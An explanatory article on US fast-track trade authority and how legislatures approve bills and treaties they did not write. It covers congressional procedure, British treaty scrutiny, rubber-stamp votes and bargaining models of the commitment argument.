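# Fast-track authority and the approval of unread bills and treaties

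## Who writes laws and treaties, and who approves them

Fast-track authority is a procedure by which the US Congress agrees in advance to vote on a trade agreement as a whole, within a fixed time and without amending it. It is one formal example of how legislatures routinely approve trade agreements, spending bills and treaties that most of their members did not help write and have not read. The practice is old and generally lawful, and it has both defenders and critics. Complaints about "unread bills" tend to treat writing, reading and approving a text as one job, though different people usually do each.

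### Writing, reading and approving

Government lawyers write most bills in countries like Britain. In the United States, bills are written largely by congressional committees and their staff, often with help from agencies and interest groups. Diplomats from the countries involved write treaties together, so a legislature that wants to change a clause has to send its government back to renegotiate. A chamber's rules can require that a text be available before the vote, but they cannot make members read it.

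The framers of the US Constitution did not clearly intend to separate writing treaties so sharply from approving them. The Constitution lets the president make treaties "by and with the advice and consent" of the Senate, and many scholars think the advice was supposed to come during the negotiation. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, George Washington went to the Senate chamber in August 1789 to consult senators about proposed treaties with Native American nations in the South. Observers reported that the visit frustrated him so much that he vowed never to repeat it. Presidents since then have generally negotiated treaties first and then taken the finished text to the Senate.

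Alexander Hamilton defended dividing treaty-making between the executive and the legislature in the Federalist Papers, the essays that argued for adopting the Constitution. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* quotes him calling the executive "the most fit agent" for foreign negotiations, but also arguing that at least part of the legislature should share in making treaties because they operate as laws. Most later arguments about approval concern how large the legislature's share should be.

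### Three American routes to an international agreement

A *treaty*, in American usage, is an agreement that needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate can also require changes. When it took up the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1795, it consented only on condition that the two countries suspend an article allowing Britain to restrict American trade in the British West Indies. Britain accepted the change.

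Both houses of Congress approve a *congressional-executive agreement* by ordinary majorities, in an ordinary statute. The 2020 agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) is an example. The president's negotiators settled the text with Mexico and Canada, and Congress then passed an *implementing bill*, which approved the agreement and changed domestic law to fit it. Congress can also give its approval beforehand. In the CLOUD Act of 2018, it authorised the executive to conclude data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments, within limits set by the statute. Those agreements had not been written when Congress voted, so members could not have read them.

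An *executive agreement* in the narrow sense is one that the president concludes without specific approval by Congress. An example is the Vietnam Peace Agreement of 1973, which ended American participation in the war. Lawyers also use the term for every binding agreement that does not go to the Senate as a treaty, including congressional-executive agreements. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of all US international agreements. That figure uses the wide sense, so it includes agreements that Congress approved.

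The president and Congress mostly decide which route an agreement takes, because the courts have stayed out of it. The Supreme Court accepts that some executive agreements are valid, but no court has held that they can always replace treaties, or specified which subjects require a treaty approved by the Senate. When plaintiffs argued that NAFTA was void because it had not gone through the treaty process, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question. The route for trade agreements is nonetheless settled. The Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce, and both houses have approved all 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States has made, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

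### Parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a majority in the chamber that would have to approve its treaties, so the people who negotiate a treaty often also lead that majority. Most constitutions still require parliamentary consent for at least some treaties. Arabella Lang, head of public law at the Law Society of England and Wales, cited research from 2019 in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025): 148 of the 185 constitutions examined required consent for some or all treaties. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, a study of 101 countries between 1815 and 2013, describes a sustained trend towards parliamentary involvement, alongside alternative procedures that let executives bind their countries without it.

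Britain is in the minority of countries that don't require a legislative vote to approve a treaty. Its government lays a treaty before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it unless one of them objects. The Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, calls this a negative procedure.

British ministers have often defended the arrangement by pointing out that the UK is a *dualist* state, where a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament passes legislation to implement it. They argue that Parliament therefore gets its say later. The example of the Nordic countries weakens this defence, because all five are dualist and still require parliamentary approval. Mario Mendez, a law professor who gave evidence at the same Lords session as Lang, contrasted Sweden's handling of the European Convention on Human Rights with Britain's. Sweden's parliament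 approved the convention even though Sweden did not then make it domestic law. The British government laid it before Parliament, which did not debate it. No implementing legislation followed, because ministers thought British law already complied. Decades of court rulings then obliged Parliament to change statutes.

The word *ratification* has a strict sense and a looser, more common one. Strictly, it is the act by which a government or head of state tells treaty partners that the state is bound. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents. The looser sense also covers the domestic approval that allows this act, so a parliament can ratify a treaty by voting yes or by letting a deadline pass.

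### Amendable bills, up-or-down votes and omnibus bills

Members can move to amend an ordinary bill by striking a clause, adding an exception or correcting a number, and the chamber votes on the change before it votes on the whole bill. Treaties in the US Senate are formally open to amendment too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), senators first take up the treaty text, which they may amend by simple majority. They then move to a separate resolution of ratification, to which they may attach reservations and other conditions. In practice, the Senate frequently agrees by unanimous consent to skip the text and go straight to the resolution.

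An *up-or-down vote* removes these options, so members can only accept or reject the text as it stands. Suppose a senator thinks the tariff cuts in an agreement are worth 100, on some scale, and that one clause on drug patents does harm worth 10. If she can amend the agreement, she has reason to fight the patent clause. If she cannot, she compares a package worth 90 with no agreement at all and votes yes, even if she has read the clause closely and dislikes it. She would vote no only if the clause did harm worth more than 100.

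An *omnibus bill* has a similar effect because it joins many unrelated measures, and the final vote covers all of them. For example, Congress enacted the CLOUD Act, which authorises data-sharing agreements with foreign states, as the twenty-second division (Division V) of a government-wide spending act. A few years later, Congress put new rules on disclosing international agreements into the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. A member who cared about either subject still had to vote on the spending or defence policy that came with it.

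### What approval is for

Approval does three things for a text, and a vote can do one of them without the others.

The vote of approval gives a text its authority, since the people who wrote it have no right to bind anyone on their own. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement meant to support domestic potato prices by keeping imported potatoes from being sold as food in the United States. The court reasoned that power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress and is not inherent in the presidency. The precedent is weaker than it may appear, because the agreement also violated a procedure Congress had already set, and that alone might have invalidated it. Because this authority depends on the vote and not on how well anyone prepared for it, a statute is binding even if nobody read it.

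Approval *checks the content* by giving people whose interests differ from the drafters' a chance to catch mistakes and refuse bad bargains. Goldsmith (2025), in *Treaty scrutiny*, writing as chair of the Lords committee on international agreements, points to an oddity: the British Parliament examines primary legislation line by line but does not do the same for treaties. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), he credited this complaint to Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on the constitution, who thought it illogical to require assent to every word of a law but not even to the essence of a treaty. The check can also work before any vote. Several peers had argued in an earlier debate that a negotiator gains from being able to tell the other side that a demand will not get through Parliament. Negotiators can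 say this credibly only if Parliament sometimes refuses.

Approval by recorded vote also *makes legislators answerable*, because voters can see how each one voted and judge them by what the text turns out to do. The British negative procedure does this poorly. If 21 days pass without an objection, the treaty completes its parliamentary stage, yet no member has taken a position on it that a constituent could look up.

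### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

In *Legislation at Westminster*, Russell and Gover set out to challenge the popular picture of Parliament as a rubber stamp, with a docile majority that approves what the government puts before it. A glossary from OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks, uses a related term, *legislative deference*, for a legislature that gives up power either by doing nothing or by approving anything the other branch wants. A particular vote is a rubber stamp if the legislature would have approved the text whatever it said.

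The question of whether different text would have changed a vote is more informative when it covers only what the drafters might plausibly have written, such as a longer patent term, a wrong figure in a tariff schedule, or a new power for an agency. Without that limit, hardly any vote is a rubber stamp, because almost any legislature would object to a clause abolishing it if somebody pointed the clause out. With the limit, votes fall along a range, from those that a small defect would have changed to those that only a scandal would have changed.

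A long run of government victories does not prove that a legislature is a rubber stamp. Russell and Cowley (2015), in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, drew on more than 6,000 parliamentary votes, among other evidence, and concluded that critics had focused too much on visible influence. Critics had overlooked negotiation behind the scenes and what political scientists call anticipated reactions, where ministers leave something out of a bill because they expect their own side to object. Such a bill passes comfortably, but members' views on its content have already shaped it. This is a serious objection to identifying rubber stamps from voting records alone, but any legislature that never refuses anything could use it as a defence, so it should carry weight only where there is evidence that drafters did hold back. Conversely, a bill that passes by one vote after a bitter debate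 may still have been rubber-stamped if every member voted with the party and would have done so for a quite different bill.

A vote can also respond to a treaty's content but have little effect. In January 2024 the House of Lords voted against ratifying the government's asylum agreement with Rwanda until further guarantees were in place. That was the only vote against a treaty under the current British statute, according to PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*. But the Lords could not block ratification, because the government may override their vote by laying a statement of its reasons before Parliament.

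Data protection law has a standard for much the same problem. European rules restrict decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, and a company might try to escape them by having an employee sign off on the computer's decisions. Under *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), this does not count as human involvement if the employee has no actual influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Legislators nearly always have the authority at least to vote no, but their competence and attention are more doubtful.

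Those doubts come in three kinds, which the complaint "they didn't read it" tends to blur. *Not reading* means the member never looked at the text. That alone does not make the vote a rubber stamp, because a trusted colleague or adviser may have read it and would have pointed out any serious problem. *Not understanding* can remain after careful reading. If a bill replaces a phrase in a subsection of another statute, a reader can't tell what the change does without consulting that statute and knowing how the courts have applied it. *Not caring* means that knowing what the bill does would not change the member's vote. A member who sincerely promised the party leader a vote before the text existed would vote the same way after reading every page with a lawyer's help.

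More time before the vote helps members who would read the text if they had time, and expert staff help those who read it but cannot follow it, but neither remedy helps when members have already promised their votes.

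## How fast-track approval of trade agreements works

When Congress grants fast-track authority, it agrees to vote on trade agreements by a deadline and without amendments, but it can still reject them. In exchange, the president must pursue negotiating goals that Congress has set and keep its committees informed during the talks. Congress last granted this authority in the Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015, which, after an extension, covered agreements signed before 1 July 2021.

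### From tariff cuts to fast track

Congress set tariff rates itself for about 150 years. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president sign tariff agreements and put them into effect by proclamation, changing existing rates by up to 50 per cent. Congress did not have to vote on the individual agreements. It renewed the president's power 11 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Address Tariff Barriers in Trade Agreements* (2025). Harry Truman used the power to bring the United States into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Congress was in effect approving texts it had not seen, but the risk was small because a president could change only tariffs and import restrictions, within set limits.

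In the 1960s negotiators turned to *non-tariff barriers*, such as safety and certification requirements, antidumping measures and government purchasing rules. An agreement on these could require changes to many parts of US law, and no percentage cap could limit those changes. Congress could therefore no longer approve agreements in advance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019) explains. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress let the president go on proclaiming tariff cuts but required a bill for everything else. Section 151 of that act contains the timed, no-amendment procedure for the bill. Congress has dozens of expedited procedures, but *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* (Beth, 2016) notes that most of them cover resolutions that approve or disapprove a presidential proposal. Section 151 is one of the few that cover substantive legislation,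 which may run to many detailed provisions.

Presidents have often used both powers for the same agreement. After the Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s, Jimmy Carter proclaimed the tariff cuts and took the non-tariff agreements to Congress, which approved them in the Trade Agreements Act of 1979. In 2019 Donald Trump used the tariff power alone, without a vote in Congress, for an agreement with Japan that reduced or removed tariffs on 241 categories of goods. Some members of Congress objected that he had also changed a beef quota, which a power to cut tariff rates might not cover.

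Section 151 is still on the books, but a bill can use it only if Congress has passed a temporary grant that covers the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) lists seven such grants:

| Grant | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Act of 1974 | 323–36 | 72–4 |
| Trade Agreements Act of 1979 | 395–7 | 90–4 |
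| Trade and Tariff Act of 1984 | 386–1 | 96–0 |
| Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 | 376–45 | 85–11 |
| 1993 extension for the Uruguay Round | 295–126 | 76–16 |
| Trade Act of 2002 | 215–212 | 64–34 |
| 2015 act | 218–208 | 60–38 |

Support in the House fell from near unanimity to a margin of three votes in 2002, but several of the earlier acts also contained much other trade law, so the votes don't measure support for fast track alone. The 2002 act renamed it *trade promotion authority*. The authority lapsed from 1994 to 2002, from 2007 to 2015, and again on 1 July 2021.

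Negotiators must sign an agreement while a grant of fast-track authority is in force, but Congress can vote on it much later. The United States signed agreements with Panama and South Korea in June 2007, the year the 2002 grant lapsed. Congress passed both implementing bills under that grant in October 2011.

### Objectives, notices and consultations

The 2015 act lists 13 "overall" negotiating objectives and 21 "principal" ones. The overall objectives are broad, such as reducing barriers to trade and investment. The principal ones cover subjects like agriculture, intellectual property, labour standards and digital trade in more detail. An agreement qualifies for fast track if it "makes progress" towards the objectives that apply to it. This test is loose, and Congress judges whether an agreement meets it.

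Congress can also set the objectives too late to guide negotiators. When it took up the 2015 act, negotiators had almost finished the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among 12 countries. The New Republic's *Obama's Intraparty Trade Fight Has Officially Begun* quoted Richard Trumka, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, complaining that the administration already claimed to have met all of Congress's objectives "even though they haven't been set". The article predicted that the TPP would probably meet them anyway. But with the agreement so nearly complete, Congress could use the objectives only to judge the result.

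Congress put more precise demands into the timetable. Two committees receive most of the information: Ways and Means in the House and Finance in the Senate, which handle taxes and tariffs and which congressional staff call the *revenue committees*. Beth gives these time limits:

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before talks | At least 90 days before they start | President notifies Congress of the plan and its objectives |
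| | At least 30 days before they start | President publishes the objectives online |
| Before signing | At least 180 days | President reports to the revenue committees on any proposals that might change laws against dumped or subsidised imports |
| | At least 90 days | President notifies Congress of the intention to sign, and gives the details to the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency |
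| | Within 30 days of that notice to Congress | A federal advisory committee on trade reports its opinion |
| | At least 60 days | President publishes the text online |
| After signing | Within 60 days | President lists the changes to US law that the agreement would need |
| | Within 105 days | ITC reports on the likely economic effects |
| | At least 30 days before submitting the bill | President sends Congress the final legal text and a draft plan of administrative action |
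| | No deadline | President submits the implementing bill |
| After submission | 45 session days | House committees consider the bill, then lose control of it |
| | 15 more session days | House votes |
| | At least 15 session days after the House bill arrives | Senate committees consider it, then lose control of it |
| | 15 more session days | Senate votes |
| | 20 hours | Maximum floor debate in each chamber |
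| Before entry into force | At least 30 days | President notifies Congress that the partner country has taken the steps needed to comply |

Members therefore have time to read a trade agreement. The text is online for at least two months before the signing, and Congress gets the final version at least a month before the bill. The ITC's economic study may appear more than three months after the signing. It can help members decide how to vote, but by then it is too late to help the negotiators.

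The act also requires consultations throughout the talks. Each chamber has an advisory group made up of five members of its revenue committee, including the chair and the senior member from the other party, plus the leaders of any other committee whose subjects the talks affect. The US Trade Representative, who leads the negotiations, must accredit the group's members as official advisers to the American delegation. A majority of either group can require the president to meet with the group. Members outside the groups have weaker rights, but they can ask for briefings, see negotiating documents (including classified ones), and send their views to the revenue committee.

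### The mock markup

A *markup* is the session in which a committee amends a bill before sending it to the floor. Section 151 rules this out for implementing bills, so the revenue committees mark up a draft beforehand. They work from the agreement's text, the president's list of legal changes and what they have learned during the talks. Members propose and vote on amendments, often with administration officials taking part. Each committee then sends its preferred text to the president.

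The two committees usually hold separate sessions. In the past, they then held a "mock conference" to agree on a single text. More recently, each committee has sent its own version to the administration, which has combined the two in consultation with both committees.

No statute mentions the mock markup. It began when Congress was preparing the Tokyo Round legislation in the 1970s, and the committees have used it for trade agreements ever since. In its report on the 2015 act, the Ways and Means Committee wrote that it expected the administration to make no changes "beyond those recommended by the Committees". The president is legally free to ignore this expectation, but the committees can respond by trying to take away the fast track.

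The mock markup changes only the bill, because the governments have already signed the agreement. The committees can decide how US law will carry out a clause on drug patents, for example, but they cannot rewrite the clause. Besides approving the agreement and the administrative plan, the bill may contain only provisions "strictly necessary or appropriate" to carry the agreement out. Debates in mock markups have often been about what this phrase allows. Beth argues that the committees' reading normally prevails because they also control most of the ways to challenge a bill's eligibility.

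Senators who dislike something in the agreement itself can record their opinion in a separate resolution, which has no effect on the agreement or on US law. On 31 July 2003, the Senate approved agreements with Chile and Singapore and adopted a resolution by unanimous consent giving its view on their immigration provisions.

### From submission to the vote

The president can submit the bill on any day when both chambers are in session. The party leaders in each chamber must then introduce it or have other members do so. They introduce it "by request", which means the sponsor doesn't necessarily support it.

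The committees can recommend the bill, recommend against it, send it on without a recommendation or do nothing. If a House committee does nothing for 45 session days, it automatically loses the bill and the House can take it up. The House then has 15 session days to vote. Trade bills nearly always affect tariffs, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so the Senate generally waits for the House's bill. Senate committees get at least 15 session days with that bill, and the full Senate has another 15 to vote. These periods add up to a maximum of 90 session days, which can take much longer on the calendar because only days when a chamber meets count.

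On the floor, a simple majority can vote to take up the bill, and members cannot debate that motion. Debate on the bill itself lasts at most 20 hours, and members cannot offer amendments or send the bill back to committee. Section 151, as OpenJurist reproduces it, forbids the presiding officer to consider a unanimous consent request to lift the ban on amendments. Since neither chamber can change the text, both pass the same version, which goes straight to the president.

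These rules matter more in the Senate than in the House. The House has long considered tax and tariff bills under "closed rules" that prohibit amendments. Instead of following the statutory procedure as written, it usually adopts its own rule for each implementing bill, with much less than 20 hours of debate. In the Senate, opponents of an ordinary bill can keep debate going unless 60 senators vote to end it, but they can't do this under fast track. The Senate passed the agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) by 55 votes to 45 in 2005. Under the ordinary rules, those 45 opponents could have blocked it.

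Fast-track rules still do not fully guarantee a vote. If nobody moves to take up the bill, or the chamber votes against doing so, the statute does not make clear how anyone could force a final vote. If a two-year Congress ends before both chambers have voted, the bill dies and the president has to submit it again.

### How Congress can take the fast track away

The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so neither can permanently bind itself. The 2015 act provides two kinds of resolution to withdraw the fast track from a particular agreement. Each chamber can also use its general rules to do so.

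A *procedural disapproval resolution* declares that the president has "failed or refused to notify or consult" as the act requires. The act defines this to include signing an agreement that makes no progress towards the negotiating objectives, so members can also use the resolution to object to an agreement's content. It takes effect only if the House and the Senate each adopt one within 60 days of each other. Any member can introduce a resolution, but it can reach the floor under the act only if the revenue committee approves it and, in the House, the Rules Committee does too. Unlike an implementing bill, a resolution is not automatically released from committee after 45 days, so a revenue committee can keep it from the floor by not acting on it. Neither chamber had ever adopted such a resolution when Beth wrote in 2016.

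Beth also found that a committee could protect an agreement it favoured by reporting another kind of resolution that the act provides for. This resolution states that proposed changes to the laws on dumped and subsidised imports conflict with Congress's objectives, and it doesn't affect the fast track. But once a committee has reported it, a procedural disapproval resolution on the same agreement can no longer get expedited consideration in that chamber.

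The *consultation and compliance resolution*, introduced in 2015, lets one chamber withdraw the fast track for itself. In the Senate, the Finance Committee must report such a resolution if it meets on an implementing bill and does not recommend the bill. The resolution then faces the Senate's ordinary debate rules, so its supporters need 60 votes to bring it up if opponents filibuster, and they get only one attempt. In the House, members can use the resolution only if the Ways and Means Committee sends the implementing bill to the floor without a favourable recommendation. They cannot use it if the committee holds the bill until its 45 days run out.

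House leaders can avoid section 151 more easily, through the chamber's ordinary rules. The Rules Committee, which normally acts for the majority party's leadership, can propose a rule exempting a single bill from the section, and a simple majority can adopt it. The Senate has no practical equivalent, because opponents can usually filibuster such a proposal.

Beth argues that these arrangements shift congressional influence to the period before the bill exists. The committees see the negotiating positions, write much of the implementing bill and can threaten to withdraw the fast track. He thinks this may give Congress control "comparable in many respects" to its control over ordinary legislation. The argument is convincing for the revenue committees, but much less so for other members, who can read drafts and write to the committee but cannot propose amendments in the mock markup or on the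 floor. They can only vote yes or no on the finished text. House members already face much the same limits when they vote on a tax bill under a closed rule, so senators outside the Finance Committee lose the most.

### The Uruguay Round, Colombia and the USMCA

The Uruguay Round was the set of world trade talks that created the WTO. The existing fast-track grant covered only agreements signed by the end of May 1993. The talks were still under way then, so Congress extended the grant for this one negotiation. The United States signed the agreements in April 1994. The House passed the implementing bill by 288 votes to 146 on 29 November, and the Senate passed it by 76 to 24 two days later. Members could not vote to remove individual clauses. The two-year Congress was in its final weeks, so the bill would have died if either chamber had failed to vote.

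The 1994 act lets Congress vote every five years on a resolution withdrawing its approval of the WTO agreement. The House rejected such resolutions by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Members introduced two more in the 2019–2020 Congress, but neither came to a vote. By then, Congress would have been deciding whether to leave a system that had operated for 25 years rather than whether to join a new one.

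The agreement with Colombia is the case where fast track failed. The two governments signed it in November 2006. By early 2008 the Bush administration and the revenue committees had not resolved their disagreements, and the committees had held no mock markups. On 8 April 2008 the president started the statutory clock by submitting a bill that his administration had written on its own. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 not to apply the fast-track procedures to the bill in that chamber. Supporters argued that the House could still consider the bill in the ordinary way, but it did not do so during that Congress. A later president resubmitted the agreement, and both chambers approved it in October 2011.

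The Colombia vote supports Beth's account of who holds the power. The president was legally entitled to bypass the committees, but when he did, the House took away the fast track within two days. The vote also shows that the promise of a timed vote gives a foreign government little protection if a House majority wants to break it. Colombia had signed its agreement under a grant of authority that offered such a vote, and it waited more than three years after the bill's submission to get one.

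On 30 November 2018, the United States, Mexico and Canada signed the *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA. The House approved the implementing bill more than a year later, on 19 December 2019, by 385 votes to 41. The Senate followed on 16 January 2020, by 89 to 10. NAFTA had passed the House by only 234 to 200 in 1993.

One dispute over the USMCA gives some evidence that Congress influenced the negotiations. American officials first proposed that the agreement expire after five years unless the president chose to continue it. At hearings during the talks, members of Congress objected that a mandatory review would create uncertainty and discourage investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The final text has a 16-year term with a joint review after six years. It isn't clear how much the members' objections contributed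 to the change, because Canada and Mexico had also opposed the American proposal on much the same grounds.

Congress also wrote duties for the executive into the USMCA implementing act, including that the Trade Representative must seek public comments at least 270 days before a joint review and give the committees precise recommendations at least 180 days before a six-year review. The first review took place on 1 July 2026, and the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form. The agreement remains in force until 2036 unless the three countries extend it or one withdraws. The 2015 act covers only changes agreed before its cut-off date, so it does not cover any substantial change they make now. If a revision requires changes to US law, Congress will have to pass a bill, which the Senate could amend or filibuster without a new grant of fast-track authority. Some revisions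 might not need Congress at all. Adrian Smith, who chairs the House trade subcommittee, told Semafor that "there's a path" where Congress "wouldn't even have to vote on it" (*Republicans back Trump's USMCA punt*, 2026).

### Has Congress ever voted an agreement down?

Congress passed all 17 implementing bills on a Congressional Research Service list of votes on free trade agreements and the Uruguay Round. Sixteen passed under fast track. The exception was the 2001 agreement with Jordan, which passed by voice vote in both chambers. CAFTA-DR came closest to losing, passing the House 217 to 215.

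An unbroken record like this would fit a Congress that approves whatever it is sent, but it could also arise because presidents choose when to submit a bill and have little reason to submit one that will lose. The United States signed the TPP in February 2016, but no president ever sent Congress a bill to implement it, and in January 2017 the new administration told the other countries that it would not ratify. The agreements with Panama and South Korea waited more than four years for a vote. Russell and Cowley described the same effect at Westminster, where defeats are rare partly because ministers anticipate them. The Colombia vote is firmer evidence that approval is not automatic, because a president submitted that bill against the committees' wishes and the House refused to take it up on his terms.

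Congress has also refused the authority itself. In September 1998 the House voted 243 to 180 against renewing fast track, and the lapse lasted four more years. An early version of the 2002 grant passed the House by one vote, 215 to 214. In June 2015 the House voted 219 to 211 for fast track but rejected a linked measure to help workers who lose their jobs to trade, 302 to 126. Because the two had to pass together, the package failed. Six days later the House passed fast track on its own. In these votes, members were deciding whether to give up the power to amend trade agreements, many of which had not yet been written.

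Congress had not renewed the general authority by November 2026. In February 2025, Senators Chris Coons and Jerry Moran proposed a narrower bill to authorise a comprehensive trade agreement with the United Kingdom (U.S. Senate, 2025). Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped negotiate the 2015 act, introduced a broader bill in July 2026, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Introduces Bill to Reassert Congressional Authority Over International Trade* (2026). The bill would require Congress to approve tariffs that presidents propose under three existing laws, and it would make the Trade Representative's office a separate agency with its own inspector general. These provisions would not restore a timed vote on trade agreements.

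Trump used the fast-track vote under the 2015 act only once, for the USMCA, and Joe Biden never used it before the authority expired. Since then, presidents have continued to make trade deals by other means. In *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, LeClercq (2026), a former official in the Trade Representative's office, writes that when Democrats won Congress in November 2026, they were debating how to take tariff powers back from the president and overlooking Congress's role in setting the objectives for negotiations. She thinks that role was Congress's main say in trade talks, and that members gave it up when they let the authority lapse.

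## Why a legislature would give up the power to amend

The usual justification is that Congress gets better agreements by giving up amendments, because foreign governments will not make their best offers if Congress can reopen the deal. This *commitment argument* is plausible, but it depends on what Congress would do with the power to amend and on how well members understand the texts they vote on.

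### The commitment argument

Trade negotiators exchange concessions. Suppose a foreign government agrees to admit American beef, which its own farmers oppose, in return for lower American tariffs on its steel. A Congress with the power to amend could strike out the steel clause and keep the beef clause. The foreign government would then have to accept the deal without the steel concession or start again, having already revealed how much it was willing to give. A government that foresees this has good reason to hold back its best offer or stay out of the talks.

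In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that based the duty on some imports on the price of competing American goods, but Congress did not approve the change. When Congress was writing the Trade Act of 1974, the Senate Finance Committee reported that trading partners had expressed "an unwillingness to negotiate without some assurances" of a vote within a definite time. *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2007) quotes the committee's report and adds that other governments put strong pressure on American officials to obtain fast track for the Uruguay Round.

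This is good evidence that partners wanted an up-or-down vote, but weaker evidence that Congress gained from one. A foreign government might prefer fast track simply because it expects softer terms from a president than from Congress.

### Two-level games

The political scientist Robert Putnam generalised the problem in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. At *Level I*, negotiators bargain with each other. At *Level II*, each negotiator's own side decides whether to ratify the result. Putnam uses "ratify" for any decision at home that an agreement needs to work. In his sense, unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme agreed with the International Monetary Fund have failed to ratify it.

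Each side's *win-set* is the set of agreements that would get the necessary majority at home in an up-or-down vote. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. Putnam includes the up-or-down vote in the definition because both sides must ratify the identical text. If one side changes the text, it has rejected the deal unless the other side accepts the change. Legislators also face an up-or-down vote when a bill returns from a conference committee, which settles the differences between the House and Senate versions. Putnam quotes Representative Lynn Martin on why she supported the 1986 tax reform despite her worries about it: "The choice today is not between this bill and a perfect bill".

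Putnam distinguishes two ways a government can break its word. In *voluntary defection*, it reneges because it benefits from doing so. In *involuntary defection*, its negotiator wants to keep the promise but cannot get it ratified, as happened with the American Selling Price. A good reputation is little protection against involuntary defection, because the other side may trust the president completely and still doubt Congress. Fast track removes only part of this risk, because Congress can still vote no.

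But Putnam also gives a reason not to reassure the partner too much. A large win-set makes agreement easier but lets the other side push the negotiator around. A small one can be an advantage, and several British peers made a similar argument for a Parliament that sometimes says no. During the Panama Canal treaty talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. If a win-set is too small, however, it doesn't overlap with the other side's and no deal is possible.

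A negotiator therefore does best by convincing the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that anything slightly more generous will probably fail. Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, President Jimmy Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and discussed his political problems at length with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. This persuaded Schmidt that Carter could not remove price controls on American oil immediately but could do so by 1981.

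### A worked example

In a simple model, a single number measures how far a trade agreement opens the American market, and it stays at 0 without an agreement. Legislators differ in how far they want to open the market, and the median legislator, whose vote decides the outcome, wants 3. The president's negotiators, who draft the text, want 7. The partner country accepts nothing below 4. Everyone prefers a result closer to their own ideal, and a legislator who is indifferent between the agreement and no agreement votes yes.

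If Congress can amend the text freely, it moves the number to 3. The partner refuses, the deal fails and the number stays at 0, so the legislator ends up 3 points from what she wanted.

Under an up-or-down vote, the legislator can only choose between the text and 0. Her ideal is 3, so she will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. The partner insists on at least 4, so any text from 4 to 6 can succeed. The drafter, whose ideal is 7, chooses 6. The agreement passes, but the legislator is still 3 points from her ideal, so she has gained nothing by giving up amendments. The drafter is now 1 point from the drafter's ideal instead of 7.

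Political scientists call this the *agenda-setter model*, which dates to a 1978 article by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. Whoever writes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can push it to the limit of what voters will accept, and that limit depends on what happens if they refuse. Suppose that without a deal the number would fall to –2, because the partner would retaliate by closing its market and American industries would demand protection in return. Voting no would then leave the legislator 5 points from her ideal, so she would accept anything up to 8, and the drafter could get the full 7. She would accept more because the alternative is worse, even though her views on trade have not changed.

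Congress can recover some of the gain by setting a limit in advance. If it grants fast track only for texts at 5 or below, the drafter submits 5 and the legislator ends up 2 points from her ideal, which she prefers to no deal. A limit of 4 would be better for her, but a limit of 3 would leave her with no deal because the partner would walk away. To set the best limit, Congress has to know how far the partner will go when the talks have barely begun. The negotiating objectives in the 2015 act are much looser limits of this kind.

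The example understates how well the free-amendment procedure could work. A Congress that knew the partner's minimum would amend the text to 4, not 3. The partner would accept, and the legislator would be only 1 point from her ideal, as close as the perfect limit would bring her under fast track. The commitment argument therefore depends on a reason why Congress would not stop at 4. The simplest reason is that Congress does not know the partner's minimum. A partner whose real minimum is 4 has an incentive to claim that it is 5 or 6, so Congress cannot easily tell whether the partner is bluffing or would really refuse.

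### Why Congress might not stop in time

Congress may also use fast track to stop its own members from competing for trade protection in ways that leave most of them worse off, as Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2012) suggest in *When is it Optimal to Delegate*.

Suppose a country has three districts with one industry each. A tariff protecting an industry is worth 10 to its district, but it raises prices and costs each of the three districts 4, so the country loses 2 overall. If members can amend a trade agreement, any two of them can combine to protect both their industries. Their districts each gain 10 and pay 8, for a profit of 2, while the third district loses 8. Before the bargaining starts, nobody knows who will be left out. If each member is equally likely to be, each can expect to lose 1.33 on average, so all three would rather ban amendments in advance.

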